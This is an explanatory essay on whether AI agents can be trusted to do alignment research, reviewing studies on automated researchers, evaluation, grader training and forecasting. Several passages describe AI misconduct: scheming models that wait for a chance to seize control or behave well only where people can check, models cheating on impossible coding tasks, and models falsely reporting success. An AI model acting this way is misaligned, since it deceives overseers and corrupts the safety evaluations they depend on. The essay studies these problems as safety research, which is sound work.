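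Anthropic's automated researchers are good examples of alignment research with quick results. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's unreliable labels. Each method was scored by the fraction it closed of the gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and the agents reached 0.97 in five. The best method also worked on maths and code, but another failed on code, and one of the top methods brought no clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents to work on ten measurable problems, including deception and jailbreaks. The agents tried 1,601 methods, and the best ones also worked on an unseen benchmark and on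 larger models. They beat the ideas of 28 safety researchers, who had no chance to revise theirs. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't help.

When answers come this quickly, a lab may not need much taste. Wen, Qiu and colleagues point out that it can try many different ideas and keep whatever works. The test of hidden experiments in safety papers, *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, grew out of a related worry that AI agents without taste might speed up capabilities research, where trial and error works well, while safety research falls behind.

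Developers can use a backtest to shorten the wait for answers about later models. They could take safety methods from 2024, try them on models from 2026 and record which ones still work. But testing 500 methods on one new model doesn't give 500 independent results about which methods keep working, because all the results depend on how that model happens to differ from its predecessors.

Researchers would get confirmation that a model will try to seize control only when the catastrophe happened. Not seeing an attempt would be ambiguous, because the model may be safe or may be waiting for a better chance.

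### How safety research could mislead a lab

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute make the most detailed case against relying on AI agents for this research. They criticise a plan in which each generation of AI studies whether the next one is safe. The research ends in an estimate of the probability that the new model isn't scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own).

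They argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if the agents doing the research are trying to help. Human judgment is systematically flawed on some of the tasks involved. Researchers have to decide what a test on a weak model implies about a strong one, and how to combine many uncertain findings. They also need strategic taste, the ability to judge which research directions deserve resources.

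Training on human approval makes the remaining errors harder to find. Suppose an agent's papers contain 20 serious errors, of which reviewers would notice 10. Training removes those 10, so the papers get better, but reviewers who used to catch half of the errors now catch none of the 10 that remain.

Agents can also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Many of today's errors are easier to catch. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples.

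Combining the evidence is difficult because agents that share weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a lab starts out thinking a model is as likely to be scheming as not, and ten papers each favour "not scheming" by two to one. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 1,024 to one, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave. If there is still a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers are therefore uninformative, the probability of scheming is about 5%, roughly fifty times higher. A hundred more papers based on that theory would hardly lower it.

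Other sciences also make shared mistakes, but they can usually correct them. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed in the aether, a medium supposed to carry light waves, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. But a lab that wrongly decides a very capable model is safe might release it before anyone discovers the mistake, and the harm could be permanent. Labs learn from ordinary releases, so this argument applies mainly to the first models that could cause such harm.

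Bowkis and colleagues also consider a case close to a judge trained on late results, in which a developer trains a model to predict the outcomes of existing honesty tests, then asks it to design an experiment that reveals whether another model is honest. The model may learn a lot about what drives other models' behaviour, but if the tests don't reliably measure honesty, it mostly learns what makes a model pass them. The developer also can't measure how well the skill carries over without a way to recognise a good honesty experiment.

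Unlike an agent trained on approval, a judge trained on results gets no reward for preferring a persuasive proposal that then fails. Its remaining mistakes are the ones that experiments don't reveal. Reviewers may miss different ones, so the judge and the reviewers could each catch some of the other's errors. However, if hundreds of agents use the same judge to choose their projects, they will all neglect whatever it undervalues.

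### Judging alignment work like other science

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), is more optimistic, mainly because much alignment work is ordinary experimental science. For example, researchers found that training a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave in many other ways. Other people can repeat that experiment, vary it and test rival explanations, much as biologists do. They can also look inside the model and run experiments at computer speed. Carlsmith therefore expects this work to be about as hard to evaluate as biology or physics, where people have a good record of evaluating research. Companies that want AI to do biology will also have to solve many of the same problems.

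Carlsmith worries more about what he calls conceptual research, which people can't check with an experiment or a proof when they need to judge it. One example is an argument that a safety plan covers every serious threat. People can only think about such arguments and debate them, and judging by philosophy and futurism, this often fails to produce agreement.

Carlsmith proposes having AI do a huge amount of experimental work first, and using that work to find better ways of judging conceptual work. Researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reproduce the results with the AI's help. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which methods help people find them.

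Experiments can also test whether judgment transfers. If people can judge answers to problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. Success on level 2 is some evidence that the model's judgment will transfer to level 3. Carlsmith notes that this test doesn't work on a scheming model, which could behave well only on problems where people can check its answers.

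Critics worry that even an honest model may have learned to recognise research that looks good to people rather than research that is good. Both kinds of model would score well on levels 1 and 2, where people judge well, and their scores would differ only on level 3. A developer could use late results to distinguish them on level 2, by building the test from cases in which experts preferred the idea that later failed. A model that has only learned the experts' taste will do badly on those cases, while one that has learned what works should do better.

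### Conceptual judgment in ordinary science

Another objection is that experimental science depends on conceptual judgment too. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay gave an example from neuroscience. Two methods of measuring how long brain cells take to reabsorb a chemical signal gave answers of about 1 and 10 milliseconds. Both results were repeatable, so someone who trusted only experiments might conclude that the time varies with the circumstances. According to the commenter, one method rested on a false assumption and was measuring something else, probably how fast the chemical leaves the gap between cells.

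Carlsmith agrees that scientists need this kind of thinking, but he defines conceptual research by how people can check it. If someone suggests that a method measures the wrong thing, an experiment can test that.

The commenter replied that this works only when the AI finds a flaw. Researchers can check a specific objection, such as "your test doesn't measure honesty, because the model can detect that it is being tested", but they can't check a verdict that nothing is missing. This is a serious problem for a judge of alignment research, because its most important verdict may be that a safety argument has no gaps. Developers could plant gaps and count how many the judge finds, but nobody knows how to plant gaps that no human has thought of.

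The objection also gives some reason for optimism. If good experimental science requires conceptual judgment, a model can't become very good at predicting experimental results without learning some of that judgment. It is unclear how much it learns, since many results may be predictable from simpler patterns, such as newer methods usually outperforming older ones.

### Training without a checker

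In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 on an alignment research task that has no automatic check: reading a research proposal and writing a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment. They used about 300 proposals from two fellowship programmes for training and 60 for testing. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, stood in for a human expert, writing a report on each plan and scoring it.

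Real experts can't grade every plan, so in most versions a weak grader based on Haiku provided the reward during training. The plans improved at first, but within a few hundred training steps the expert's scores began to fall while the weak grader's kept rising. To fix this, Ye and Benton paused training from time to time, collected the expert's reports on new plans and used them to correct the grader.

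The table shows how much of the possible improvement each method achieved, where 100% is the gain from training directly on the expert's scores. That training used on the order of 100,000 scores.

| Method | Share of the possible improvement | Use of the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Improve Haiku's instructions without training it | 25% | Hundreds to thousands of reports |
| Train with the uncorrected weak grader | 39% | Only to decide when to stop |
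| Correct the grader by giving it new written guidelines | about 35% | About 30 times less than direct training |
| Correct the grader by fine-tuning it on the expert's reports | 100% | About 10 times less than direct training |

Fine-tuning therefore made expert feedback much more effective, while written guidelines were no better than leaving the grader unchanged. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, but the gap between 39% and 100% is large.

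The expert's reasons mattered as well as its scores. In a parallel experiment on short stories, a grader that learned only from the scores stopped being useful within 200 training steps of each correction. Graders that learned from the full reports held up much better. This may be a bad sign for training on late results, which usually show which idea won but not why.

Nobody carried out Haiku's plans, so the 100% means only that Opus rated them as highly as plans from direct training. The method also needs an expert who can tell when the weak grader has gone wrong. On questions where the expert's judgment is flawed, training could continue long after the plans had started to get worse. Even the fine-tuned version that needed the least work from the expert began with 3,000 graded plans, which would take a person 500 hours at ten minutes each.

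Getting better at one hard-to-verify task may not help a model much with others. A developer of TASTE, the benchmark on which the best model matched safety researchers' preferences on 60% of pairs, argues informally that if such gains carried over well, models would probably be much stronger already. The developer expects labs to train taste on research with clear metrics anyway, but is unsure how far that taste will extend to research without them, and adds that taste may carry over better in future models.

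### The closest existing test

Nobody seems to have tested whether training a judge on research results helps it choose between alignment proposals. Baig and colleagues describe TASTE as the first benchmark of how well models evaluate AI safety research, but they tested general models on it, not models trained to predict outcomes.

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment, which tested forecasts of whether training a given model on a given dataset would make it noticeably more prone to a problem such as deception or sycophancy. The researchers trained 17 models on datasets from a pool of 32 and used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 problems before and after training. This gave them more than 5,000 forecasting questions with known answers. They built their forecaster using results from weaker models, then tested it on 426 questions about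 the five most capable models and datasets it hadn't seen.

The experiment is therefore practice for predicting how later models will behave. The forecaster has a language model read the dataset and rate how strongly it encourages bad behaviour. A simple formula, fitted to past results, combines those ratings with how common the problem is and how prone the model being trained was to it beforehand.

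The forecaster had an AUC of 0.80, where guessing would score 0.5. Its Brier score (lower is better) was 0.134, while always forecasting 22%, roughly the share of test cases in which the problem appeared, would score about 0.17. Leading models without special training had AUCs between 0.48 and 0.65, so general ability wasn't enough. Fine-tuning an open-weight model on the same results raised its AUC from 0.55 to 0.68. The forecaster's performance levelled off after about 1,000 training examples, which suggests that a narrow alignment question may not need a huge number of labels.

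But the forecaster learned to predict multiple-choice answers, which are only a proxy for how a model behaves in use. When Chen, Lee and colleagues used its forecasts to remove suspect examples from a training dataset, the resulting models usually did better on the multiple-choice questions. In longer conversations with an automated auditor, the benefit was too small to distinguish from chance. Bowkis and colleagues worry about this kind of gap, though here a second test allowed the researchers to detect it.

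### A direct test

A direct test could start with two copies of one model. The developer takes the 6,000 pairs of ideas from *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes* and removes jailbreaking methods and anything else about safety. The developer then trains the first copy on the remaining pairs, and the second on the same pairs with the winners assigned at random, so that it learns the format but nothing about which ideas work. Without this control, the first copy might appear to have gained taste when its answers had only become more consistent.

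Both copies then judge pairs of new proposals for reducing measurable problems such as sycophancy. People write some of the proposals and AI agents write the rest. An agent carries out every proposal, including those that both copies rate poorly, and the winner in each pair is the one that does better on a benchmark the agent never sees. Experienced safety researchers judge the same pairs before any results are in.

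If the control is right on 55% of pairs and the trained copy on 65%, and their mistakes are unrelated, the developer would need about 380 pairs to detect the difference four times out of five, or about 590 if one label in ten is wrong. With TASTE's 92 pairs, the developer would detect a difference of that size only about a quarter of the time, even with perfect labels. The developer should therefore plan for about 600 pairs, or 1,200 proposals. Three training runs per proposal, each lasting half an hour as in the study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, would take 1,800 GPU-hours in total, about as much as 28 typical experiments in the study that measured the price of a label.

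The pairs where most of the researchers chose the loser would be especially informative. If the trained copy beats the control on those too, it has learned something the researchers didn't know.

The developer could then repeat the experiments on larger models, and again a year later on their successors, without training the judge further. If the judge's lead over the control shrinks from ten points to two, a lab would have little reason to trust it on even more capable models. If the lead stays near ten points, that would be the best evidence so far that a lab can rely on such a judge slightly beyond the results the lab can check.
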